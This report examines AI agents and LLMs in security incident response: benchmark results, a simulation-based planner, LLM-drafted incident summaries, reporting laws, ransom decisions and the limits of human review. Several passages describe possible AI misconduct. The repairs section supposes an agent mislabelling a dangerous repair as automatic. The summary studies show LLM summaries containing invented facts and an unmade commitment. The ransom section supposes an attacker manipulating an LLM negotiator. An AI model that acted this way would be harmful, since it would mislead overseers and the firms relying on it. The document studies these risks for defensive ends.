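Some of these failures came from a poor routine. When the researchers gave agents a written procedure based on how experts investigate and organise repairs, GPT-5.4's planning score on one computer rose from 26% to 83%. The procedure contained no answers specific to the test. But GLM-5.1's detection scores fell by 11 and 12 points on two computers, perhaps because it stopped searching once it had finished the listed categories. A firm that uses such a checklist should tell the agent to search beyond it too.

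### What a perfect score would not show

Even an agent that scored 100% might fail on the accounts firm's network. Each test covers one disk, but the intruder may have moved from the laptop to the file server or a colleague's account. A disk copy also omits anything that ran only in memory, and the benchmark's attacker can't react when defenders remove his access.

The LLM judges assessed the repair plans as text, and nobody carried them out, so a command that looked correct could still fail on the real machine or stop a program that payroll needs. The benchmark awards marks for considering business effects, but it includes no finance manager to correct a wrong assumption.

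Legitimate access is also easier to recognise in the test than in a real firm. On the Windows computers, agents had instructions to leave alone any access key with a particular label, because it belonged to the evaluators. In a real firm, a backup program may still use an unlabelled key created by an administrator who left last year.

The same instructions include a useful form of human control. The agent must mark each repair as automatic, needing approval or blocked. If a command could lock administrators out of the machine, the agent must not write it out, but must describe the risk and leave that step to a person. However, the agent assigns the labels itself and could mark a dangerous repair as automatic, so the firm would still need limits outside the agent's control, as it does for containment.

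### A planner that simulates the recovery

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* describes a method intended to reduce this kind of planning error. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu presented it at the Network and Distributed System Security (NDSS) Symposium in February 2026. The method recommends one action at a time and simulates what might follow before choosing. A security operator then decides whether to carry out the plan.

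The researchers began with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is small enough to run on ordinary commercial hardware. They trained it further on 68,000 examples of incidents with suitable responses. They based 500 of the examples on attacks on their own test network and used larger LLMs to generate the rest.

In a new incident, the planner works like this:

1. It takes in a description of the network, the logs and the alerts. Software picks out details such as the names of known weaknesses, looks them up in outside threat intelligence and adds the results.
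2. The LLM estimates progress on six parts of the response: containment, assessment, preserving evidence, removing the attacker, preventing a repeat and restoring services. Each part has a value from 0 (no progress) to 1 (complete).
3. The LLM proposes three possible next actions.
4. For each action, the same LLM simulates the rest of the recovery three times. It predicts the new values, chooses another action and continues until it predicts that all six have reached 1.
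5. The planner chooses the action with the shortest average recovery, updates the six values and repeats the process.

In the accounts case, the simulations might produce these results:

| Proposed action | Actions needed in three simulations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| End the account's open sessions and reset its password | 4, 5, 6 | 5 |
| Search the file server for the remote-access program | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
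| Reinstall an unaffected print server | 7, 8, 9 | 8 |

The planner would choose to end the sessions and reset the password. Reinstalling the print server would be a hallucinated action by the paper's definition, because it would leave the expected time to recovery unchanged. Simulation can filter out such an action if the LLM predicts that it won't help. But if the LLM wrongly identifies the print server as infected, all three simulations may repeat the mistake.

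### What the proof requires

Hammar and colleagues prove that the planner will avoid hallucinated actions if at least one of its options is useful, it runs enough simulations and

δ > 2η × *J* × (*J̃* + 1)

Here δ is the smallest reduction in recovery time from any useful action, and η is the largest error in the LLM's predictions of what an action will do. *J* is the longest expected recovery time in reality, and *J̃* is the longest expected recovery time under the LLM's predictions.

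This condition is very strict because it requires the LLM's predictions to be almost perfect. For example, if both recovery times are ten actions and every useful action saves at least one action, η must be below 1/220, or about 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 2. Simulation may still help when the condition isn't met, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Proposing more actions makes it less likely that all of them are useless. If each of three actions has an independent 40% chance of being hallucinated, the chance that all three are is 6.4%. Extra actions help much less if the LLM gets certain incidents wrong every time. If it always fails on the same 40% of incidents, it will fail on them however many actions it proposes.

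The definition of hallucination is also narrow. It covers only actions that have no effect on recovery time, and the proof assumes that all other actions help. This leaves out actions that make recovery harder, such as wiping the only copy of a client's files.

### The measured recovery times

The researchers tested the planner on logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets and on five false alarms. They counted most actions as one unit of time and actions with unnecessary steps as two.

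| Method | Average recovery time, in units | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 13.46 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.28 | 12.3% | 4.2% |

The planner's recovery time was 22% shorter than o3's and 17% shorter than Gemini's. Its recoveries failed only slightly less often than Gemini's, and the failure rate matters more than speed if a failure leaves the attacker inside. The larger models also belong to an older generation than many of those in SecRespond.

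Planning accounted for much of the improvement. Without it, the small model needed about 21 units, more than any of the larger models. Hammar and colleagues don't report giving a larger model the same planning procedure, so the results don't show whether the small model would still do better if both used planning.

These units don't measure time. In another example from the paper, preserving evidence takes 120 minutes of a 151-minute recovery, while containment and assessment together take one minute. A planner that counts every action equally could choose a plan with fewer actions that takes far longer. A firm can enter its own estimates and add costs for interrupting a service, but staff have to supply those figures.

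### Assumptions a person must check

In one of the paper's examples, the plan for a ransomware attack is to disconnect the infected server, look for other infected machines, copy the disk, wipe it, upgrade the operating systems and restore the data from "a trusted backup". The order is sensible, but the plan only works if someone knows which backup to trust, and that may be the hardest decision in the recovery.

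Before following such a plan, someone should check several of its assumptions:

- **The logs cover the attack.** If the firm has no logs from a second office, an intruder there won't appear in the plan.
- **The network description is current.** A missing server may contain another foothold.
- **The attacker has really lost access.** The LLM's value of 1 is a prediction, so the team has to test old passwords and search for known traces.
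- **The time and cost estimates fit the day.** Payroll deadlines change them.
- **The backup is clean and usable.** Staff should restore it on an isolated machine first.

Hammar and colleagues consider human oversight necessary for critical decisions and leave tests in a working SOC to future research. Without those tests, the planner provides stronger evidence that simulation can improve written plans than that simulation can shorten real incidents.

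### Wrong restoration and wrong isolation

An employee usually notices when an AI system wrongly isolates her laptop, because she can't work. But if a team restores a laptop while an intruder can still open its files, everything may appear to have gone well because the employee can use it again.

| | Wrong isolation | Wrong restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate result | A healthy system goes offline | A compromised system returns to the network |
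| Who is likely to notice | Its users, often quickly | Perhaps nobody until the attacker acts |
| How to correct it | Reconnect the system and deal with any missed deadline | Isolate it again and search everything the attacker could have reached |
| Cost of waiting for a person to decide | An attacker may continue if the alarm is real | The business waits longer for the system |

Restoring a system with the attacker's foothold still in it can also leave the firm without a clean backup. If the firm keeps each backup for 30 days and the foothold remains for longer, every remaining backup may contain it.

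Human approval is usually easier to justify before restoring a system than before isolating it. While a system is properly isolated, the attacker can't use it to reach other systems, so the main harm from another hour of checking is another hour of downtime. The system's owner can estimate that harm. At a hospital it may be severe, and doctors may reasonably choose to use a partly checked system that is closely monitored.

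Reconnecting the file server in stages can make it easier for the accounts firm to notice and reverse a wrong restoration. Twelve payroll staff could use the server first, with no outside connections, while analysts watch for the intruder's known address and program. An AI agent could monitor the logs and be allowed to disconnect the server if either appears, unless payroll is running. The incident lead and the finance manager would decide together when to let everyone else back in.

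## Incident reports, legal notification and ransom payments

While engineers decide whether the file server can go back into use, others need an account of the attack. The directors want a one-page summary, the client wants to know whether anyone opened its files, and the firm may have days or hours to notify a regulator. Practitioners ranked report writing among the best uses of an LLM, which can draft all of these texts from the investigators' notes, but someone still has to decide what the firm asserts and to whom.

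The investigators in the accounts case know that the intruder opened 900 files, but they have no record of data leaving the network. A draft might read "the attacker stole 900 files", "the attacker opened 900 files" or "we have no evidence of theft". The first goes beyond the evidence. The other two are true, but the third could lead a customer to think her data is safe, when the firm has no log that would show a theft. Whoever sends the report has to choose the wording and may have to defend it later.

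### An LLM's summaries of 50 Google incidents

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025), Kramer, Rosique and colleagues tested how well an LLM writes the short summary that closes an investigation and goes to managers, auditors and lawyers. They recruited 18 security analysts at Google, two thirds of whom had more than ten years' experience, and used 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023. They ran the experiments from July to December 2024 with one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each incident, the model received everything in the ticket except the final summary. This included analysts' early comments that had since turned out to be wrong.

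In the first experiment, 15 analysts read the tickets and chose between the original human summary and the LLM's. They preferred the human one 128 times and the LLM's 83 times. The researchers then sorted the analysts' reasons:

| Type of incident | Preferred human | Preferred LLM | LLM left out important details | LLM made a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud intrusion | 29 | 14 | 10 | 22 |
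| Cryptocurrency mining | 21 | 22 | 11 | 18 |
| Exposed password or key | 25 | 17 | 16 | 18 |
| Malware | 33 | 9 | 26 | 17 |
| Phishing | 20 | 21 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 128 | 83 | 73 (35%) | 89 (42%) |

Human summaries also left out details. In 41% of comparisons, analysts credited the LLM with including relevant details, many of which were missing from the human summary. They questioned the facts in the human summary in only 4% of comparisons, so invented facts were much more specific to the LLM than omissions were.

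The percentages are shares of comparisons, not of summaries, because about four analysts judged each of the 50 LLM summaries. They also depend on what analysts chose to mention. In a second experiment, analysts had to correct the LLM's drafts and reported fixing at least one factual error in 59% of them, so 42% may be too low. Some of the omissions may come from the instructions to write two or three sentences without technical words or dates.

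Several of the mistakes would have mattered to a lawyer. One summary implied that security software had blocked some malware before it ran, but the first stage had run. Another left out that investigators had found no evidence of anyone using an exposed key, a finding that could determine whether the firm has to notify anybody. A third said that a project's owner was improving security. The ticket didn't mention this, so including it in a letter to a regulator would present a commitment that nobody had made.

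### Summaries written jointly

In the second experiment, analysts edited 75 LLM-drafted summaries and wrote 67 others from scratch. They typically changed about 27% of a draft. They found editing easier than writing from scratch for 36 of the 75 drafts and harder for 13. Editing took an average of 250 seconds and writing from scratch took 310, but this difference could be due to chance.

Two analysts who had not taken part then compared each edited draft with the original human summary. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%), preferred the original in 17 and rated the two equal in 17.

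This result is less solid than it looks because it comes from two people and the summaries were written under different conditions. Analysts wrote the originals during ordinary working days, perhaps with other incidents waiting, while the joint versions came from an experiment whose instructions listed what a good summary contains. A second attempt under those conditions might have been better even without AI. Kramer and colleagues could have checked this by comparing the joint summaries with the 67 that analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment, but they report no such comparison.

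Thirteen of the people who did the editing answered a survey. Five thought that starting from an LLM draft improved quality, five thought it reduced quality and three saw no difference. One valued writing the summary because it made them step back from the details and check that the investigation had answered its original questions and followed every lead. An analyst who starts from an LLM draft could save a few minutes but miss that check. In the accounts case, an analyst who has to write down how the intruder got in may realise that nobody has looked at the colleague's account.

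The error rates describe one model from 2024 with one prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now several generations old, and no published study appears to have repeated the comparison with a newer model. A firm that wants a current figure could repeat the first experiment on its own closed tickets. All 211 comparisons would take analysts about 12 hours at the median of 3 minutes 23 seconds each.

### What starts each legal clock

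Several laws set deadlines for reporting an incident, and the deadlines start from different events. The table covers four sets of rules. The fourth set, under the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), is not yet in force.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Judgement required | Who is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules (Form 8-K, Item 1.05) | The company decides that the incident is material | Four business days | Would a reasonable investor consider it important? | The listed company; an authorised person signs the filing |
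| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), notice to the authority | The organisation becomes aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours, where feasible | Is a risk to people unlikely? | The "controller", which decides how and why to use the data |
| GDPR, notice to the people affected | The same | Without undue delay | Is the risk to them likely to be high? | The controller |
| EU NIS2 Directive | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month after the notification | Could it cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others? | The organisation, under national law |
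| CIRCIA | The organisation reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Is the incident substantial? | The covered organisation |

The GDPR's 72-hour notification period starts when an organisation becomes aware of a personal data breach. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first, so an alert alone does not usually start the period. Suppose the rule in the accounts case fires at 2:10 a.m. on a Thursday and the lead declares an incident at 2:20. At 10:00 that morning, the finance manager points out that the intruder opened the folder of passport scans. The deadline falls on Sunday whether the 72 hours run from 2:20 or 10:00. The firm might count from 10:00, but a regulator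 might count from 2:20 because anyone could have guessed that a payroll folder contains personal data.

Article 33 lets the firm supply information in phases, so its account need not be complete by the deadline. If the notice is late, the firm must give reasons. It can skip the notice only if a risk to people is unlikely, but it must still record the breach. An LLM can count the passport scans and fill in the form, but someone has to judge what could happen to the passport holders. A missing or late notice can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

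In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only when the risk is high. A firm should check whether the proposal has become law before relying on either deadline.

NIS2 covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. In the early warning, an organisation has to state little more than whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact, and the final report describes the likely cause and the measures taken. If the incident is still ongoing when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report and submits the final report within a month of the end of its response.

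Using AI could make a legal reporting period start earlier. If the agent in the accounts case writes at 2:12 that the intruder has "probably opened payroll records", the firm has a timestamped record of that conclusion. None of these rules specifies whether a machine's finding counts as the organisation's own awareness or belief. A regulator could argue that the firm should have known at 2:12, particularly if the firm had chosen to let the agent investigate at night. It is prudent for a person to read the agent's findings promptly and to record their reasons if they reject them.

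### Deciding that an incident is material

Under the American securities rule, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the company decides that the incident is material. If it decides on a Monday, it must file by Friday. To stop companies putting off the decision, the rule requires them to make it without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The filing goes to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and is public. It must cover the incident's nature, scope and timing and its actual or likely effect on the company, but can leave out technical details that would hinder the response.

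Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. An LLM can assemble much of the information needed to judge this, such as the revenue that depends on the affected systems, the contracts with penalty clauses and the number of customers involved. Suppose an attack costs a company with $2 billion in revenue only $80,000 in working time. A director who knows about an unannounced merger might still consider the attack material after learning that the intruder opened the folder containing the merger's terms.

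The wording of a disclosure matters as much as its timing. In October 2024 the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC accused it of describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew about two intrusions. An LLM that drafts this year's filing from last year's could easily carry over a sentence saying that attacks "could" happen when they already have. Only someone who knows about the attacks and has the authority to disclose them can correct that sentence.

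Banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05, its cybersecurity disclosure rule, according to DLA Piper's *The Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules* (2025). InvestmentNews' *Rethink cybersecurity disclosure rule, SIFMA urges SEC* (2025) reports their arguments that the rule forces companies into premature statements and that criminals exploit it. In November 2023, for example, the ransomware group ALPHV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack, although the new deadline had not yet taken effect.

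The associations repeated their request in April 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026). National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* (2026) says a wider proposal to simplify disclosure may include cybersecurity. But none of the changes described in A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), dated 23 November, alters Item 1.05, so companies still have to plan for the deadline of four business days.

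### The unfinished rule for critical infrastructure

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its reporting duties begin only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) puts a final rule into effect. The agency sent that rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, after missing its September target. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the rule was still under review on 11 November. A new CISA reporting form, released on 9 November, does not change anyone's duties. The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

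The thresholds are known only from CISA's proposal of April 2024. Under the proposal, an incident must actually jeopardise a system or its information, so an imminent attack, which NIST counts as an incident, would not count under CIRCIA. The incident must also be substantial, for example by seriously disrupting operations. An estimated 316,000 organisations would have to comply, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). They would have to report any ransom paid after a ransomware attack, even if the attack itself was too small to report.

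According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), organisations would also keep records related to a reported incident for two years under the proposal. A firm that used AI in the investigation should assume that these records could include the AI's output, and ask a lawyer whether they also include prompts and discarded drafts. Multiple LLM drafts with slightly different accounts of the attack would be awkward to explain. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises companies to involve lawyers in assessing an incident, so that everyone works from the same facts within a legally privileged investigation.

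CIRCIA lets a covered organisation use a third party, such as a law firm or an insurer, to submit its report, but the organisation remains responsible for meeting the reporting duty. It would probably be at least as responsible if it gave the work to software instead.

### Whether to pay a ransom

Suppose the intruder had encrypted the file server and demanded $200,000 for the key. Each day without the server costs the firm $40,000, and restoring it from backups would take six days. If the firm pays, the key has a 70% chance of working, and the server would then be back in three days. If the key fails, the firm has lost those three days and must still spend six days restoring from backups.

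| | Backups are usable (six days) | Backups are gone (20 days to rebuild) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusing | $240,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected cost of paying | $392,000 | $560,000 |

On these invented figures, refusing is better if the backups work and paying is better if they don't. AI can help to fill in the table by testing backups, estimating restoration times and collecting reports of whether this group's keys have worked before. But the table leaves out much of what the directors have to weigh. Payment funds further attacks, and nobody can verify a criminal's promise to delete stolen data. The intruder may still have a way back in, so the firm has to search for footholds whether or not it pays. For a hospital, twenty days without records could kill patients, and its directors should not enter that harm in the table as $40,000 a day.

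Payment may also be illegal. US sanctions forbid Americans from dealing with listed people and groups, some of whom run ransomware operations. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) warned in a September 2021 advisory that it can impose civil penalties even on a payer who did not know the recipient was listed. Under EU sanctions rules, a payer who neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect this is usually not liable.

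A firm can usually wait to identify an outside attacker, but not if it is considering paying a ransom, because paying a group under sanctions can be unlawful. An AI system can compare the ransom note, the malware and the payment address with known groups and with the sanctions lists. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the group is not under sanctions, because criminals can create a new payment address for each victim and groups change their names. If the system reports an 85% chance that the group is not under sanctions, there is still a 15% chance that the payment would be unlawful. Executives, with a lawyer's advice, have to decide whether the firm will take that risk, and an AI agent should have no access to the firm's money.

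Some public bodies cannot legally choose to pay a ransom. North Carolina forbids its state agencies and local governments to pay, and the UK government said in July 2025 that it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure.

Paying a ransom does not end a company's reporting duties. According to SEC staff guidance from 2024, a company that has paid and recovered its systems must still decide whether the incident was material.

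### Contacting the attacker and the police

A firm may write to an attacker without meaning to pay, to gain time or ask for proof that the attacker has the files. Each message gives the attacker information. A reply within five minutes suggests panic, and a question about a discount suggests that the firm has decided to pay. An LLM can translate the attacker's messages, summarise how the group has negotiated before and draft replies. If the LLM also sent the replies, the attacker could try to get it to reveal the firm's insurance limit or make an offer that no director had approved. North Carolina's ban on ransom payments by public bodies also forbids them to communicate with the attacker.

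Private firms are generally free to decide whether to call the police, but they must still meet any duty to notify a regulator. One reason to call is that OFAC treats a prompt and complete report to law enforcement as a significant point in a payer's favour if the payment turns out to breach sanctions. Police also sometimes have the decryption keys. The FBI secretly obtained keys from the Hive ransomware group and, by January 2023, had given them to more than 300 victims under attack. A listed company also needs the US Attorney General's agreement to delay its public filing, which it can get only if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

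Executives may hesitate to report an incident because a report can draw attention to the firm's own failings or commit staff to helping an inquiry while they are still restoring systems. AI can prepare the evidence, find the right agency and draft the report, so that reporting takes little time once executives decide to do it.

### Which reservations rest on law

The laws place duties on organisations and are less strict about who does the work. Which person decides is mostly a matter of custom or internal policy.

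| Decision | What rests on law | What rests on custom or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts a notice | Its contents, and liability if it is false or misleading | Having a person write or edit it |
| Whether an incident is material | The company must decide without unreasonable delay, and an authorised person signs | Giving the decision to a committee of executives and lawyers |
| Whether to notify a data protection authority | The controller must assess the risk and answer for the result | Which member of staff decides |
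| Whether to send a NIS2 notice | The organisation must meet the deadlines | Having managers approve each notice |
| Whether to pay a ransom | Sanctions, and bans for some public bodies | Board approval, where the company's own rules don't require it |
| Whether to contact the attacker | Bans for some public bodies | Using a lawyer or professional negotiator |
| Whether to call the police | Usually nothing for a private firm | Leaving the choice to executives |

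NIS2 goes furthest in specifying who is responsible. It requires an organisation's management to approve and oversee its security measures, and member states must make it possible to hold managers liable for failures in those measures. But it does not require a manager to approve each incident notice.

A firm could therefore automate some notices lawfully, and the NIS2 early warning is the best candidate. It contains little information, it goes to an authority instead of the public, and the firm can correct it in the 72-hour notification. Under the directive, notifying does not in itself increase the firm's liability. An AI system that prepared the warning and sent it after 20 hours unless someone objected would keep a firm from missing the deadline when its staff were too busy to remember it. Doing the same for a Form 8-K would be reckless, because investors may trade on a false statement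 before anyone can correct it.

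## Whether human review catches AI errors

Almost every decision that practitioners want to keep for people rests on the assumption that a person will notice when the AI is wrong. The comparison of laptops and payment servers used an illustrative value of 80% for *r*, the share of wrongful isolations that reviewers stop. If reviewers stopped 10%, the expected saving from review on the payment server would fall from $40,000 to $5,000. This is less than the $9,000 cost of waiting, so automatic isolation would be cheaper even there.

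### What a useful check needs

A reviewer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the AI, time to examine it, the competence to interpret it and the authority to refuse. Someone who approves or rejects a queue of AI proposals can lack all four, even though their name appears beside every approval.

In the accounts case, the AI made a mistake because the travel records still showed a cancelled trip. If the AI attaches the booking to its proposal to close the alert, an approver who reads the booking will probably agree, because the record itself is wrong. Phoning the employee would reveal that the trip was cancelled. If the AI and the reviewer each miss 10% of attacks for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same attack only 1% of the time. If they rely on the same records, that figure could be nearly 10%.

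An approver who receives 60 AI proposals in an eight-hour shift has eight minutes for each, assuming she takes no breaks and does no other work. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she has to skim some of them. She will rarely see any harm from skimming. If the AI is right 95% of the time, approving everything lets through about three mistakes, and she may never hear about them.

Some practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that only experts can reliably spot errors in LLM output, while others considered LLMs most helpful to junior staff. If both groups are right, LLMs are most helpful to staff who can't reliably check the output.

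An approver needs more than a "reject" button to have authority over an AI's proposals. If she rejects a correct proposal to isolate a system and ransomware spreads, she will be on record as having overruled the AI, whereas if she accepts a wrong one, she can say that she followed its recommendation. Singh and Mulgund, in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, found that security professionals considered whether they could defend an override under scrutiny. An organisation also needs to know who can stop an AI process, under what conditions and how quickly, according to ISACA's *The AI security gap*. A firm can test this by having the on-call lead refuse a proposal and stop the agent during a night-time drill.

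### Over-reliance and missed attacks

Over-reliance means accepting AI output without checking it as much as its error rate requires. Thurner and colleagues asked their 25 participants to rate over-reliance alongside invented information, bias, declining model performance and data leaks. It received the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could let a real attack through. One CISO said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," referring to the false alarms that used to be the more common complaint in SOCs.

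The ratings measure concern, and can't show how often over-reliance happens. The researchers also chose the five risks and described this one as a loss of "necessary human oversight", which may have encouraged high ratings. Participants' explanations are more informative. Thurner and colleagues grouped them into seven human factors:

| Factor | Effect on review |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts with less knowledge trust automated suggestions more than senior analysts do |
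| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | Growing trust gradually turns into uncritical acceptance |
| Time pressure | Accepting the output becomes a shortcut |
| Burnout and fatigue | Tired analysts have less capacity for critical thought |
| Presentation bias | A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation |
| Identification | Analysts feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI |

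Hiring more reviewers would help with time pressure and fatigue, but it would do little about most of the others.

Participants emphasised human verification more than any other countermeasure. This is somewhat circular, since the problem is that people stop verifying. One analyst described a "four-eyes" rule requiring at least two people to approve a playbook. The second person adds protection if they examine the evidence themselves, but they may instead rely on the first person's approval. Other participants suggested using a second LLM to look for the first one's mistakes, though it would probably repeat any that came from records both models use.

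Participants also proposed awareness training, policies on the use of AI output, and automated tests like those software developers run before releasing a change. Many wanted to prevent errors by giving the model more context. One engineer reasoned that over-reliance wouldn't matter if the LLM never made mistakes. That is true, but reviewers may check a model less carefully if it makes fewer mistakes. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, 2% of its decisions are uncaught errors. If its error rate falls to 2% but reviewers trust it so much that they catch only 20% of its errors, the figure is 1.6%, so a fivefold drop in the error rate reduces uncaught errors by only a fifth.

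Many participants wanted the LLM to give its reasoning and sources so that they could verify its answers. Two doubted that this would work. An analyst said citations were not always reliable, and an engineer warned that an LLM can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

### Explanations as a safeguard

In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of an AI's decisions in an experiment with 139 participants who had some knowledge of cybersecurity. Participants had to block malicious domains, which are web addresses that attackers use, such as the one behind the fake login page in the accounts case. The experiment used a between-subjects design, comparing participants who received explanations with others who did not.

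The explanations did not raise trust, and participants with security knowledge trusted the system less after using it with explanations. Their comments suggested that they had their own criteria for judging a domain, and that seeing where the AI drew the line may have made its decisions seem more ambiguous. The explanations neither made the task feel more demanding nor improved people's performance with the AI.

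The performance result matters more than the trust result. Lower trust is useful if it leads people to reject more of the AI's wrong answers while still accepting the right ones. Someone who rejects five more wrong recommendations and five more correct ones is more sceptical but no more accurate. An organisation therefore can't assume that adding explanations to an approval screen will help the approver catch errors.

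This is one experiment on one kind of decision, and a lack of improvement doesn't prove that explanations have no effect. With two equal groups, an experiment of this size would usually detect a difference of half a standard deviation but could easily miss a smaller one. An explanation might also be more useful for a decision about a server, where it could reveal that the AI has no information about the payroll run.

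Experiments outside security suggest why the average effect might be small. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people a price classification task with AI support. Explanations directly reduced harmful reliance on the AI, but they also increased trust in its competence and changed how participants assigned responsibility. These effects worked against each other, so an average could hide them.

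*Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes an experiment by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf in which explanations raised trust among experts but not among other people. It also describes an experiment in which non-experts used an investment assistant that was sometimes wrong. Those who also received information on why each factor mattered trusted the assistant less but appear to have performed better. Teaching reviewers about the subject may therefore be more useful than describing how the AI reached its answer.

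Confidence scores carry a similar risk. Cau (2025) cites studies in which people trusted an AI more when it displayed high confidence, and agreed with it more when they saw a high accuracy figure. This trust helps if the numbers are right. If an AI displays 95% confidence on alerts where it is right 70% of the time, the score will discourage analysts from checking the alerts that need it. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* reports that in simulated SOC work, the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could push analysts towards over-reliance or lasting scepticism.

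Singh and Mulgund found that explanations moved professionals' attention from the security signal to the explanation itself, so mental work shifted instead of disappearing. This is compatible with Roch and colleagues' finding that the task felt no more demanding. An analyst can spend the same eight minutes on an alert but use most of them to judge whether the explanation is convincing, leaving little time for the logs.

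### Unused tools

Some analysts instead ignore AI that might help them. Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *We Really Need the Help of AI*, studied the cybersecurity department of a large international financial organisation. The department employed several hundred people and had both commercial AI products and models built by its own data scientists. An informal poll suggested that few staff used them. To find out why, the TU Delft researchers interviewed six analysts, six data scientists and three leaders.

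The interviewees were generally enthusiastic about AI. One analyst said that a model could help with the many events that people just scroll through and pick out some that they missed. But analysts often didn't understand how the models reached their results, and some regarded them as "magic". One analyst felt more confident checking the logs personally and was "pretty sure" that the AI would not find what an analyst could see in them. Without a test, nobody could know whether that analyst was right, and the same is true of an analyst who trusts the AI completely.

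Some of the distrust was reasonable. Analysts described models that created extra work and produced poor results, and a data scientist said that analysts had lost much of their confidence in the team because of one unnecessary model that performed badly. Analysts received another model only after it was finished, with no explanation of its purpose. Many interviewees also mentioned fears that AI would replace analysts, which gave staff a reason to avoid even tools that worked well.

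The organisation had trouble discovering any of this. Data scientists, managers and analysts met regularly to discuss the models, but analysts rarely spoke openly in these meetings and were more honest in casual conversation. One data scientist thought they were "sometimes afraid" to admit that they weren't using all of the models. An organisation with a SOC like this could believe that AI was checking its alerts while analysts were ignoring the results.

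Slavova and Zhauniarovich traced the problem to seven possible causes:

- an organisational culture used to older methods;
- poor feedback;
- weak support from management;
- inefficient processes, including scattered data;
- data scientists' limited knowledge of security;
- analysts' limited knowledge of AI;
- worries about jobs.

The researchers acknowledge that the links between these causes and low use are logical connections, not proven effects. The study covers one organisation, and two thirds of the interviewees worked in detection and response.

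The study's suggested remedies include training for both groups, hackathons, career mentoring, and someone who collects criticism from analysts and presents it on their behalf. Simpler explanations are also recommended, because analysts were slow to interpret charts of how much each factor contributed to a model's output. The study did not test any of these remedies. An organisation should judge them by whether decisions improve, since training that persuades analysts to use a bad model would replace under-use with over-reliance.

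### How often teams notice errors

The largest recent survey on this subject comes from the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers from 536 security and IT professionals. The share whose organisations actively used AI in their security strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. Over the same period, the share reporting significant shortcomings in AI threat detection or response rose from 45% to 63%. Teams that use AI for more work have more chances to see it fail, so the increase in reported shortcomings doesn't necessarily mean that AI got worse.

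SANS also asked how often an AI security tool had led the respondent's team in the wrong direction during the previous 12 months:

| Times misled | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| 1–5 | 23% |
| 6–10 | 20% |
| 11–20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |

About two thirds had therefore noticed at least one error. This is good evidence that people catch some mistakes, but it can't show what share they catch. A team that answered "never" may have an excellent AI or may not check it properly. Ten errors noticed in 50 uses of AI would also be a much higher rate than ten in 50,000.

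Most teams don't collect the figures that would show whether human review catches AI errors. Only 25% of respondents said their organisations tracked recall, the share of real threats that the AI catches, while 45% said theirs tracked savings in time and cost. A SOC that measures only savings could mistake careless approval for efficiency, because approving every AI output is the fastest way to clear a queue.

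The 78% doesn't describe the whole profession, because all 536 respondents said that their organisations were using or planning to use AI. The report is inconsistent on this point, since it also says that 4% had no plans to adopt it. The two yearly samples may have differed in ways that affected the trends. The sponsors named by SANS (2026) include Microsoft, Google and Fortinet, which sell security products, and Bromiley works for another security company, Prophet Security. The high number of reported failures doesn't obviously promote any of these companies, but the sponsors benefit from the impression that everyone is adopting AI.

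A separate SANS survey suggests that many teams have no set point for reviewing AI output. *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, a summary by the security software vendor Elastic, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Without a defined workflow, each analyst may have to decide when and how thoroughly to check the AI.

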